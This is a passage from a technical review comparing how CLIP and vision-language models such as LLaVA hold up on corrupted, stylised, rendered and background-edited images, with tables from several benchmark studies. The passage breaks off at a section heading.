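The pilot study *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* tested six CLIP encoders on both sets. For four of them, it also tested an ImageNet-trained classifier with the same architecture. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The gap and relative drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-C are calculated from unrounded scores.

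| Network | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Gap | Relative drop | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 49% | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9 | 26.7 | 33.2 | 55% | 12.7 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 77.4 | 44.1 | 33.3 | 43% | 24.3 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 62.3 | 32.1 | 30.3 | 49% | 17.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 78.7 | 50.8 | 27.9 | 35% | 30.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 63.4 | 40.3 | 23.1 | 36% | 17.2 |
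| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.2 | 60.1 | 24.1 | 29% | 36.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 68.4 | 43.9 | 24.6 | 36% | 25.8 |
| ResNet-50x4 | CLIP | 66.3 | 34.4 | 31.9 | 48% | 21.3 |
| ResNet-50x16 | CLIP | 70.7 | 41.4 | 29.3 | 41% | 20.5 |

On natural shifts, CLIP often outperforms ImageNet classifiers even when it is less accurate on ImageNet itself. With these synthetic shifts, however, it scores 10 to 16 points below the ImageNet classifier it is paired with on ImageNet-C, and 7 to 13 points below it on Stylized-ImageNet. CLIP scores higher in only one of the 60 ImageNet-C comparisons (four model pairs on 15 corruptions), which is snow with ViT-B/32.

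Whether this makes CLIP less robust depends on the measure. CLIP's relative drop is larger in all four pairs, but its gap in percentage points is smaller in three. The exception, ViT-B/16, is doubtful because the study reports two ImageNet scores for that encoder. With the lower score, 66.9%, its gap would be 23.1 points, slightly smaller than its counterpart's.

The pilot study found that CLIP's effective robustness is comparable to that of standard models. CLIP starts with lower accuracy, and its accuracy falls about as far as the trend would suggest. This suggests that CLIP has no special protection against these corruptions, but doesn't show that it is unusually fragile.

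Raw accuracy and effective robustness can rank two models in opposite orders. CLIP's ViT-B/32 is 13 points less accurate on ImageNet than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, yet slightly more accurate on ImageNet-C (40.3% versus 39.2%). CLIP therefore looks very robust for its accuracy compared with the ResNet-50, but it is less accurate than an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 on both datasets.

The choice of network explains much of the difference. Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/32 adds under 3 points on ImageNet but almost 12 on ImageNet-C, without any CLIP training. If a baseline is fitted mostly to older convolutional networks such as ResNets, some of the robustness attributed to CLIP could therefore come from the vision transformer. Comparing pairs of models matched by network avoids this error, but the two models still differ greatly in ImageNet accuracy.

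Better test sentences do not close the gap. The pilot study searched automatically for words that improved classification when placed before the class name. Adding these words raised CLIP's ImageNet-C accuracy by less than a point on four encoders and lowered it slightly on the other two. The image vectors appear to limit accuracy, since changing the sentences cannot recover information the encoder has lost.

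CLIP's predictions are also less stable than those of models trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-P contains sequences of images in which a perturbation, such as noise, rotation or blur, changes step by step. The mean flip rate measures how often the predicted class changes along a sequence, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. ViT-B/16 scored 64.9 with CLIP training and 33.2 with ImageNet training, and CLIP's flip rate was also about twice as high in the other three pairs of models. CLIP's lower accuracy may explain some of this difference, because a small change to an image can change the predicted class when a model gives two classes similar scores.

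### Are corrupted images missing from CLIP's training data?

The pilot study's hypothesis is that CLIP does well on natural shifts because its training data included similar images but not corrupted or stylised versions. To test this, the researchers used YFCC100M, a large photo collection, as a stand-in for CLIP's unpublished data. They removed test images whose CLIP vectors were very close to that of a photograph in the collection and remeasured accuracy, which fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized-ImageNet.

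That fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it. An image with many close neighbours is probably a typical view of a common object, which is also easy to classify. Removing such images could lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2 even if CLIP's training data contained nothing like them. The collection also covers only a fraction of that data.

Familiarity alone doesn't explain the results for single corruptions either. In three of the four pairs, CLIP came closest to its counterpart on contrast and fog. With ViT-B/16, it trailed by 8 points on contrast and 10 on fog, compared with 16 on clean photographs. This could be because many web photographs are hazy or washed out. But JPEG compression is also common in web photographs, and it was among CLIP's four largest deficits in every pair, along with pixelation and the elastic transform. With ViT-B/16, CLIP trailed by 20 points on JPEG and by 22 on each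 of the other two.

### A conflicting result on restyled photographs

A second set of Stylized-ImageNet scores, from *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), is more favourable to CLIP. The paper mainly introduces a test made of generated images, but it also reports results on older synthetic sets. The table shows the accuracy on stylised images, in per cent, of the three network types that appear in both papers.

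| Network | Pilot study: ImageNet-trained | Pilot study: CLIP | Zhang and colleagues: ImageNet-trained | Zhang and colleagues: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 17.2 | 42.3 | 44.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.4 | 25.8 | 31.0 | 40.6 |

In the newer results, CLIP's clearest lead is with ViT-B/16, where it scores 9.6 points higher than its counterpart on the altered photographs. Its ImageNet accuracy is 4 points lower (68.0% against 72.1%), so it is ahead both on raw accuracy on the altered photographs and relative to any baseline that rises with ImageNet accuracy. With ResNet-101 the two kinds of training are level, and with ViT-B/32 CLIP leads by only 2 points.

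The two papers probably used different test images. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scores 17.2% in one and 44.2% in the other, a difference far too large to come from the wording of the test sentences. Every classifier score that Zhang and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/1,280, which suggests a set of 1,280 images. With a set of that size, the difference between two models would have a statistical uncertainty of roughly 2 points, which the lead for ViT-B/16 would far exceed but the lead for ViT-B/32 would not.

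The ImageNet-trained vision transformers can't serve as a reliable baseline for effective robustness, because their accuracy on stylised images doesn't rise consistently with their ImageNet accuracy. ViT-B/16 has higher ImageNet accuracy than ViT-B/32 in both the pilot study and the newer results, but on stylised images it leads by 6 points in the pilot and trails by 11 in the newer results. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scores 40.6% on stylised images, which is above the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 but below the 42.3% of the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32.

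The two papers therefore disagree about whether CLIP is worse than comparable classifiers on stylised images. Neither finds that CLIP has the large, consistent advantage on these images that it has on artworks and sketches collected from the web. One possible reason is that an artist who draws a cat adapts the whole picture to the medium while keeping the features that make the cat recognisable, whereas a style-transfer program applies its texture everywhere, including across the boundary between the cat and its background.

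Zhang and colleagues also tested models that answer in words. They asked each one to identify the main object from two options, the correct class and a wrong class to which CLIP's ViT-L/14 had given high confidence. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 89.1% on ImageNet to 64.1% on stylised images, and MiniGPT-4, another open model, from 88.8% to 69.9%. Guessing between two options is right half the time, which makes these scores look much higher than CLIP's. Rescaled so that guessing scores zero, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy falls from 78% to 28%.

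A larger language model did not help with stylised images. LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA, scored 62.6% on them with a 13-billion-parameter language model and 58.0% with a different 34-billion-parameter one. This is only weak evidence because the language models differ in more than size, but it fits the general finding that a VLM's robustness depends mostly on its encoder.

### Corrupted photographs in LLaVA

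Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, compared standard and hardened encoders inside LLaVA on corrupted COCO photographs. LLaVA wrote a caption for each image, which they scored with CIDEr. The comparison covered four encoders:

- The standard CLIP encoder, a ViT-L/14 with 304 million parameters.
- FARE4, the same type of network fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet photographs.
- Sim-CLIP4, a similar method that also needs no labels and keeps the new vectors close to CLIP's originals.
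- Robust-LLaVA-G, a ViT-G/14 with a billion parameters. Its training began with attacked image-text pairs on a web scale and ended with adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet.

All three hardened encoders were trained with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the percentage of the caption score lost between the mildest severity (1) and the strongest (5), $100\,(S_1-S_5)/S_1$, where $S_i$ is the score at severity $i$. Lower is better.

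| Corruption | CLIP | FARE4 | Sim-CLIP4 | Robust-LLaVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 |
| Shot noise | 27.9 | 53.3 | 50.4 | 28.1 |
| Impulse noise | 28.7 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 25.7 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 48.6 |
| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Zoom blur | 34.3 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 45.0 |
| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 25.4 |
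| Frost | 17.9 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 30.9 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 |
| Brightness | 3.9 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Elastic transform | 33.6 | 32.6 | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| Pixelation | 7.6 | 14.2 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| JPEG | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Mean of the 15 types | 24.3 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 34.2 |

Brief adversarial fine-tuning roughly doubles the average drop in caption score on corrupted images. The drops are largest on fog, where standard CLIP loses 14% of its score and FARE4 loses 84%, and on contrast, where every adversarially fine-tuned encoder loses at least 94%, leaving captions that have almost nothing in common with the ones people wrote.

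The large encoder does much better than FARE4 and Sim-CLIP4 on most corruptions. It even loses a smaller share of its score than standard CLIP on Gaussian noise, impulse noise, glass blur, the elastic transform and JPEG. Malik and colleagues nonetheless write that CLIP performs best on every type. Both statements could nearly be true, because the table shows the decline in scores rather than the scores themselves.

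Robust-LLaVA-G's smaller decline doesn't establish that its hardened encoder gives better captions, because it starts from a lower score. On clean photographs it scores 110.4 and standard CLIP 126.5, a ratio of about 87%. If that ratio also holds at the mildest severity, CLIP is still slightly ahead at the strongest severity of Gaussian noise, although it keeps 66% of its mildest-severity score and Robust-LLaVA-G keeps 72%. The same calculation puts CLIP ahead on every other corruption type except glass blur. This is only a rough check, because the true ratio at the mildest severity may be different.

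The measure also misses any damage already present at severity 1. An encoder whose performance collapsed at severity 1 and stayed low would show almost no decline. A caption score can hide visual damage, because the language model can write a plausible sentence from very little information.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning compromises CLIP's original ability to generalise, and that large-scale adversarial training preserves more of it. The comparison with FARE4 only weakly supports this. Robust-LLaVA-G is more than three times as large as FARE4, and its training data was far more varied. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model on the new encoder's vectors, whereas FARE4 and Sim-CLIP4 are designed to replace standard CLIP in a LLaVA already trained with it. Any of these differences could account for part of Robust-LLaVA-G's advantage.

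### Why hardening affects corruptions so unevenly

The leading explanation concerns spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky or a large shadow has low frequency, while fur, fine print and speckled noise have high frequency because their brightness changes from one pixel to the next.

A Fourier transform separates the two by writing an image as a sum of waves. For an image of $M \times N$ pixels with brightness $x(m,n)$, it is

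$$X(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}.$$

The size of $X(u,v)$ gives the strength of the wave that repeats $u$ times along one side of the image and $v$ times along the other. Subtracting the original image from the corrupted one and transforming the difference shows which frequencies a corruption affects. Much of the difference lies at high frequencies for noise, while it is concentrated at low frequencies for fog and reduced contrast.

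In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues studied classifiers trained either on images with added Gaussian noise or on adversarial images. Both kinds of training made the classifiers more robust to corruptions concentrated at high frequencies and less robust to those concentrated at low frequencies.

Adversarial training makes noise less harmful to a network and fog more harmful, probably because it teaches the network to depend less on texture and more on coarse structure. In natural photographs, large shapes and shadows usually produce big differences in brightness, while fine texture produces small ones. An attacker who may change each colour value by up to four steps out of 255 can therefore overwrite faint texture but can barely alter a large shape. After training against such attacks, the network is less affected by noise,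 which mostly disturbs detail it has learned to ignore, but more affected by fog, which obscures the coarse structure it now depends on.

The results for Robust-LLaVA-G fit this account fairly well. Its decline is smaller than standard CLIP's, or about equal, on all three kinds of noise and on JPEG compression, which mainly disturb fine detail. Its decline is 42 percentage points larger than CLIP's on fog and 65 points larger on contrast. The main problem for this account is blur, which removes fine detail but leaves coarse structure in place. An encoder that relies on coarse structure should tolerate blur. Robust-LLaVA-G declines less than CLIP on glass blur, but considerably more on defocus, motion and zoom blur.

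FARE4's results only partly fit the frequency trade-off. It again falls furthest behind CLIP on fog and contrast, and it loses slightly less than CLIP on JPEG and the elastic transform. But on noise, where the theory predicts a benefit, its decline is 22 to 25 points larger than CLIP's. FARE4 may suffer from both a frequency trade-off and general damage from brief fine-tuning on ImageNet. That would explain why its corruptions rank in a similar order to Robust-LLaVA-G's, while nearly all its losses are larger. Nobody has separated the two effects in these encoders.

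The small size of the training perturbations may be another reason why FARE4 gains nothing on noise. Strong visible noise changes many colour values by far more than the four steps allowed in training. The noise is also random, whereas each training perturbation pushes the image vector in a harmful direction. An encoder can therefore learn to resist these perturbations without becoming much more resistant to random noise.

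The failure at low contrast may have a simpler explanation than frequency. Lowering contrast pulls every pixel towards the same grey. If contrast falls to a twentieth, a difference of 100 steps between a dark dog and a pale wall shrinks to five. An encoder hardened at 4/255 has learned to ignore variations of up to four steps, so it may also ignore most of what remains of the dog. This would explain the near-total loss in all three hardened encoders, including the large one that handles noise well. If so, an encoder hardened at 2/255 should keep working at lower contrast than one hardened at 4/255, which would be easy to test.

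Standard CLIP has had no adversarial training, so the theory does not directly predict its results in the pilot study. The results are still informative because adversarial training does the most damage on fog and contrast, the corruptions on which CLIP came closest to ImageNet classifiers in three of four pairs.

### Evidence from the larger successor study

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, the 2026 successor to *Robust-LLaVA*, tested adding random noise to images before LLaVA processed them as a defence against attacks. With standard CLIP, moderate noise barely affected answers about clean images, and it raised performance on attacked images from near zero to about the level of hardened models.

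CLIP's vectors for the attacked and clean versions of an image had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 without added noise and 0.71 with it. A small, calculated perturbation had moved the vector a long way, and random noise moved it part of the way back. In a LLaVA hardened throughout, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise. Standard CLIP thus already tolerates moderate random noise quite well, so adversarial training has less to improve there than CLIP's collapse under attack might suggest.

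The successor study also helps separate the effects of adversarial training from those of narrow training data. The large encoders in *Robust-LLaVA* ended their training with adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The successor added versions that skipped this stage and compared them on clean images. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and accuracy in per cent for TextVQA.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Adversarial training | COCO captions | TextVQA |
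|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | None | 121.3 | 42.9 |
| FARE4, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet only | 108.7 | 31.0 |
| AdvXL-H, ViT-H/14 | Web data, then ImageNet | 106.3 | 21.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H, ViT-H/14 | Web data only | 122.7 | 42.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ViT-L/14 | Web data only | 120.3 | 39.0 |

Of the two ViT-H encoders, the one not adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet scores 16 points higher on captions and twice as high on TextVQA, and it roughly matches standard CLIP on both. This fine-tuning therefore seems to cause much of the loss on clean images, even when it follows extensive training on web data. It may also cause part of Robust-LLaVA-G's loss on corrupted images, since that model's encoder went through the same stage.

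AdvXLCLIP-L is a fairer test of the frequency explanation than Robust-LLaVA-G because it has the same architecture as standard CLIP and nearly the same caption score on clean photographs. This encoder should still do badly on fog and contrast if resistance to small perturbations itself causes the trade-off, but should stay close to CLIP on both if ImageNet fine-tuning causes it.

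## Rendered and pasted objects with controlled pose, size and background

Unlike corruptions, some synthetic tests change the scene in a photograph, either by pasting a photographed object onto a new background or by rendering a 3D model. Image generators can also repaint a background, but with less exact control. In ObjectNet the background, rotation and viewpoint all vary at once, so we can't tell which of them causes FARE4's 25-point drop. With a 3D model, an experimenter can turn an object upside down and change nothing else. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, in the same pose and light, the background caused the error.

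Let $A(v)$ be the accuracy when one factor, such as size, has the value $v$ and all other factors keep their default values. The effect of moving that factor away from its own default $v_0$ is

$$\Delta(v)=A(v_0)-A(v).$$

Varying one factor at a time misses interactions between factors. An encoder may recognize small objects and upside-down objects but fail on small upside-down ones. Testing every combination would reveal such failures, but the number of images multiplies with each added factor.

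### SI-Score: cut-out objects on new backgrounds

Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-SCORE*, cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of photographs and pasted them onto uncluttered nature scenes. The dataset has 611,608 images in three parts:

- Size: an upright object in the centre covers between 1% and 100% of the image, in steps of 1%.
- Location: an upright object covering 20% of the image appears at each of 441 points on a grid.
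- Rotation: an object in the centre turns in steps of 20 degrees, at four different sizes.

The size and rotation sets include only images with at least 95% of the object inside the frame. Two backgrounds for each object, 18 angles and four sizes would give 88,416 rotation images, but the dataset has 39,540. Long objects probably drop out at some angles, so the mix of objects changes with the rotation, which weakens the control a little. Every model is tested on the same mix, however.

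Yung and colleagues compared CLIP with a standard ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy was more than 10 points higher. To allow for this difference, they divided each model's accuracy by its own best result:

$$r(v)=\frac{A(v)}{\max_{v'}A(v')}.$$

A model that scores 60% with the object in its best location and 48% with it in a corner has $r=80\%$ for the corner. A model that scores 40% and 34% has $r=85\%$, so it counts as more robust even though it gets fewer corner images right.

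On this measure, CLIP was slightly more robust than the standard ResNet-50 to changes in location. It was also more robust to rotation, where its ResNet-50 encoder did better than its ViT-B/32. Results for size were mixed, with CLIP perhaps slightly ahead on small objects and the standard ResNet-50 on medium-sized ones. Yung and colleagues found CLIP's robustness to location somewhat surprising, since robustness often rises with ImageNet accuracy, but the result fits CLIP's advantage on natural shifts.

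Network design can also cause small differences like these. Two ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s with different methods of normalising signals between layers differed in their robustness to location. The location comparison used the more robust of the two, which makes CLIP's small lead more credible.

### PUG: scenes from a game engine

*PUG* (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics; Bordes et al., 2023) rendered whole scenes with Unreal Engine, software for making video games. The part designed for ImageNet classifiers, PUG: ImageNet, contains 724 3D objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Each object appears in 122 images that vary one factor at a time, covering 64 backgrounds, 18 camera angles, 18 object rotations, nine textures, seven lights and six sizes other than the default. Rendering every combination of these values would take nearly eight million images per object.

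The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the values of each factor. Yaw turns the object as if on a turntable, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it sideways. Swin-B is a vision transformer that compares nearby parts of the image first, and DINOv2 is an encoder trained on images without text. The two CLIP models are OpenCLIP versions trained on LAION-400M.

| Model | ImageNet | Yaw | Pitch | Roll | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
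|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-L | 85.8 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| Swin-B | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 34.4 | 24.4 | 5.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

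Excluding lighting, CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy gap ranges from 21 points for yaw to 46 for roll, and is 40 for background. On ObjectNet, an OpenCLIP encoder of the same type had a gap of 13 points. These gaps are approximate because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, while the rendered objects come from 151.

CLIP ViT-L/14 is 13 points less accurate on ImageNet than the ImageNet-trained ViT-L. On rendered objects, it comes within about 2 points of that model for pose, texture and background, and is 4 points ahead for size. This is much better than its result on ImageNet-C, where it trailed well behind. But Swin-B beats CLIP on every factor except texture, so a model can do comparatively well on these images without training on captions.

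More web data does not reliably help either. LAION-2B is about five times as large as LAION-400M, and a ViT-L/14 trained on it scores 2.5 points higher on ImageNet than one trained on the smaller set. But it does worse on every rendered factor except light. When the camera rolls, for example, it scores 28.2%, compared with 35.7% for the LAION-400M model. The smaller ViT-B/32 does better with LAION-2B on every factor except light.

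The very low scores in the light column could come from the coloured light, the opera house background or both. Bordes and colleagues tested the lights in an opera house, but tested the other non-background factors on a bare salt flat. Comparing white and coloured light within the opera house would separate the two effects, but the published averages combine the scores for white and coloured light.

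Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on any factor. Their p-values are consistent with a sample of nine models, in which a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant. The largest was 0.61, so there may be a trend that the sample was too small to confirm. Without an established trend, effective robustness can't be calculated for these images.

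### How the background enters the image vector

Another part of PUG helps explain why backgrounds matter. PUG: Animals contains 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. For each animal $i$, Bordes and colleagues changed the background from $a$ to $b$ and calculated how the image vector moved:

$$d_i=\phi(x_i^{b})-\phi(x_i^{a}).$$

They then measured the cosine similarity between $d_i$ and $d_j$ for pairs of different animals. Across nine VLMs, including several CLIP encoders, the similarity averaged 0.78 for changes of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. Changing the background therefore moves the image vector in much the same direction for different animals.

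This suggests that the encoder records the scene as well as the object, so the scene could shift a zero-shot prediction towards the wrong class. But the cosine gives only the direction of the movement, not its size, and the experiment doesn't connect the movement to particular errors.

PUG: SPAR tests whether VLMs can match rendered animals with captions. The best model chose the right caption for a single animal in 94% of images with a salt flat background, but in only 78% across ten backgrounds. Bordes and colleagues take this as evidence that VLMs are not robust to background changes. Part of the drop is probably due to the captions in the ten-background test, which also name the background and so raise the number of options from 32 to 320. The salt flat was also the easiest of the ten backgrounds.

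A VLM may recognize an object regardless of its location and still be unable to tell where it is. When the VLMs had to choose between a caption placing a single animal on the left and one placing it on the right, they scored between 47% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

### A newer test in Unreal Engine 5

*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg (Leinberger, 2026), tests vision models on renders of three objects from each of 55 categories in ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. The Multi-Factor set varies the viewpoint, material, background, light and fog one at a time. The Multi-Color set covers the objects in plain coloured plastic and shows every colour from every viewpoint.

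Most of the thesis's comparisons use nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an image by finding the ImageNet photographs with the most similar vectors. This method does not use CLIP's text encoder, so the scores below are not zero-shot accuracies. All scores are percentages.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Multi-Factor | Multi-Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 81.1 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| DINOv3-L | 83.3 | 38.3 | 36.6 |
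| CLIP-L, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 87.5 | 34.4 | 32.3 |
| CLIP-B | 67.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 77.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

The fine-tuned CLIP-L has the highest ImageNet accuracy but a gap of 53 points on the Multi-Factor set, compared with 42 for DINOv2-L. Some of this gap comes from near misses, such as labelling a folding chair as an office chair. Accepting any label from the right ShapeNet category raises CLIP-L's score to 45.5%.

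Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP-B's score on the Multi-Factor set from 8.6% to 25.7% but lowered DINOv2-B's from 31.7% to 29.1%. The scoring method may explain much of CLIP's improvement. Nearest-neighbour classification works best when an encoder groups its vectors by ImageNet class, which fine-tuning encourages and CLIP's original training does not. The result still matters for robust CLIP because it shows that training on ImageNet photographs doesn't necessarily make an encoder worse on rendered objects.

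### Could artefacts cause the drop?

The way these images are made could itself lower accuracy. A pasted object may have an unnatural outline or lighting that doesn't match its background, while a rendered one may have a crude shape or an unusually smooth surface. The total accuracy gap therefore has two parts:

$$A_{\text{photo}}-A(v)=\big[A_{\text{photo}}-A(v_0)\big]+\Delta(v).$$

Only $\Delta(v)$ measures the effect of the controlled factor. The rest is the loss that remains even when every factor has its default value.

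Leinberger's viewpoint results give a rough idea of the size of each part. DINOv2-L scores 81.1% on ImageNet, 43.8% on rendered objects seen from the front and 18.1% on the same objects seen from above. Accuracy therefore falls by about 37 points between ImageNet and the front-view renders, and by another 26 when the viewpoint changes. Artefacts may not explain all of the 37-point drop, because the rendered objects also come from a different mix of classes. In the same test, average accuracy across models was 63% for pianos and under 1% for buses, which suggests that problems with particular 3D models or labels contributed to the errors, as well as rendering in general.

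Yung and colleagues offer three replies to the objection. They used objects cut out of real photographs, and earlier work had successfully trained segmentation models on pasted images. They also averaged over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background. Finally, they compared models with one another instead of relying on absolute scores.

The first two replies are limited. A model trained on pasted images may have learned to ignore the artefacts, so testing it doesn't show that they are harmless to a model without that training. Averaging reduces the influence of any one object or background but can't remove a fault that all the images share.

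The third reply is stronger, but it assumes that artefacts multiply a model's accuracy by the same factor $k$ at every value $v$. The measured accuracy is then $k\,A(v)$, and $k$ cancels out when Yung and colleagues divide by the model's best score, even if CLIP and the ResNet-50 have different values of $k$. But $k$ may change with $v$. For instance, the outline makes up a larger share of a small object, so a bad cut-out may do more harm at small sizes. CLIP might also tolerate such outlines better if its web images included more collages and product cut-outs than ImageNet does. Its apparent robustness to size would then come partly from familiarity with pasted pictures.

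Bordes and colleagues found that a ResNet-101 recognised at least one image in all but three of PUG's 151 classes, and argue that its failures on other images of those classes are probably due to the changed factors. But one correct image is weak evidence that the network can recognise a class. Its accuracy on locomotives was only 0.31%, which could be luck. Most classes also contain several 3D objects, and the network may recognise one but not the others.

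Leinberger's comparison across benchmarks provides better evidence that rendered tests measure something real. Across 28 encoder configurations, rankings on the Multi-Factor set correlated at 0.89 with rankings on PUG, 0.83 with those on ObjectNet's photographs, and only 0.60 with those on ImageNet. The Multi-Color set's correlation with ObjectNet was 0.94. Artefacts could still lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing the order, so these correlations support comparisons between models more than estimates of the size of any gap.

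### The missing test of adversarially trained encoders

None of these three works reports a score for an adversarially trained encoder or tests models such as LLaVA. Leinberger excluded generative models to avoid results that depend on prompt wording.

The robust CLIP encoders FARE and TeCoA lose much more accuracy than standard CLIP on ObjectNet, which is the closest evidence for how they would handle rendered objects. Encoders rank similarly on rendered objects and ObjectNet, so FARE and TeCoA would probably do worse than standard CLIP on rendered objects too. This is an extrapolation, because the correlations come from encoders without adversarial training.

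SI-Score's size series could also test whether a loss of faint detail on small objects explains the result on ObjectNet. If it does, FARE4 should fall further behind CLIP as the object shrinks, and FARE2 should fall behind more slowly. An equal loss at every size would suggest that fine-tuning did more general damage.

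## Real objects on generated backgrounds

An image generator can repaint the background of a photograph and leave the object in place. This avoids the artificial surface of a 3D model and the hard outline of a pasted cut-out. But the generator may also alter the object, or paint things around it that make it easier or harder to recognise.

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed results for CLIP. With the same objects throughout, CLIP's average accuracy rose by 4 points on one kind of generated background and fell by 45 points on another.

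### How ObjectCompose repaints a background

The method has three steps:

1. FastSAM, a model that finds the outlines of objects, receives the class name and produces a mask of the object.
2. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the scene in a sentence.
3. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, repaints everything outside the mask according to a text prompt.

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of 20 steps. It works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. At every step it estimates the noise both with and without the prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

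$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z,i,m)+w\big[\epsilon(z,e,i,m)-\epsilon(z,i,m)\big].$$

Here $z$ is the current latent, $i$ and $m$ are the compressed photograph and mask, $e$ is the prompt in vector form, and $w=7.5$ sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. A decoder then turns the latent into an image, redrawing the object along with the background, so the object's pixels may change slightly despite the mask.

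Malik and colleagues made five kinds of background:

- Class label: the prompt names only the object's class, as in "This is a picture of a dog".
- Caption: the prompt is BLIP-2's description of the original scene.
- Colour: the prompt asks for a vivid red, green, blue or colourful background and doesn't mention the object.
- Texture: the prompt asks for a textured background, again without the object.
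- Adversarial: the process starts from the caption and then searches for a background that causes an error.

The adversarial search adjusts both the latent and the prompt vector over 30 iterations, so as to raise the classification loss of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, $F$, on the generated image $I_{\text{adv}}$ with correct class $y$:

$$\max_{z,\,e}\;L\big(F(I_{\text{adv}}),y\big).$$

Unlike the attacks used in adversarial training, this attack can change background pixels by any amount. It also targets the ResNet-50 rather than CLIP, so it harms CLIP only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

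### ImageNet-B, ImageNet-E and LANCE

ImageNet-B started from 30,000 ImageNet validation photographs that a group of seven ImageNet classifiers recognised. Malik and colleagues removed those with no clear boundary between object and background, such as a tent in front of a mountain, which left 15,000. They then kept only the 5,505 with very accurate masks, which came from 582 classes. Their main comparison uses a smaller set, ImageNet-B1000, with two photographs from each of 500 classes.

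Two earlier projects edited photographs differently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, took 4,352 photographs from 373 animal classes and edited each in 11 ways, which included changing the object's size, position and direction as well as its background. They used existing masks and no text prompt. To control the background, they steered a diffusion model with a measure of visual complexity,

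$$L_c=\sum\big|\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(x))\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\mathcal{A}$ extracts the strength of each wave. Steering towards a low value gives a plain background, and towards a high value a busy one. A further version adds adversarial guidance.

Zero-shot CLIP scored 80.0% on the original ImageNet-E photographs. It lost 11.6 points on plain backgrounds, 15.3 on busy ones and 36.1 with adversarial guidance. A ViT-B classifier trained on ImageNet lost 5.3, 8.4 and 26.6. However, when Li and colleagues added noise and removed it without steering the result, CLIP still lost 4.9 points and the ViT-B lost 0.8. Up to a third of CLIP's loss on busy backgrounds may therefore come from the diffusion process.

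*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) alters photographs by editing their captions. A language model changes one element of a caption written by BLIP-2, such as the background, an adjective or the visual style. A diffusion model then regenerates the whole photograph to match the new caption, without a mask to confine the change, but reuses some of its internal calculations to keep the rest similar. On 15 classes that classifiers tend to recognise by context, CLIP's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 48.3% and a ResNet-50's from 79.9% to 74.0%.

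### Accuracy on the new backgrounds

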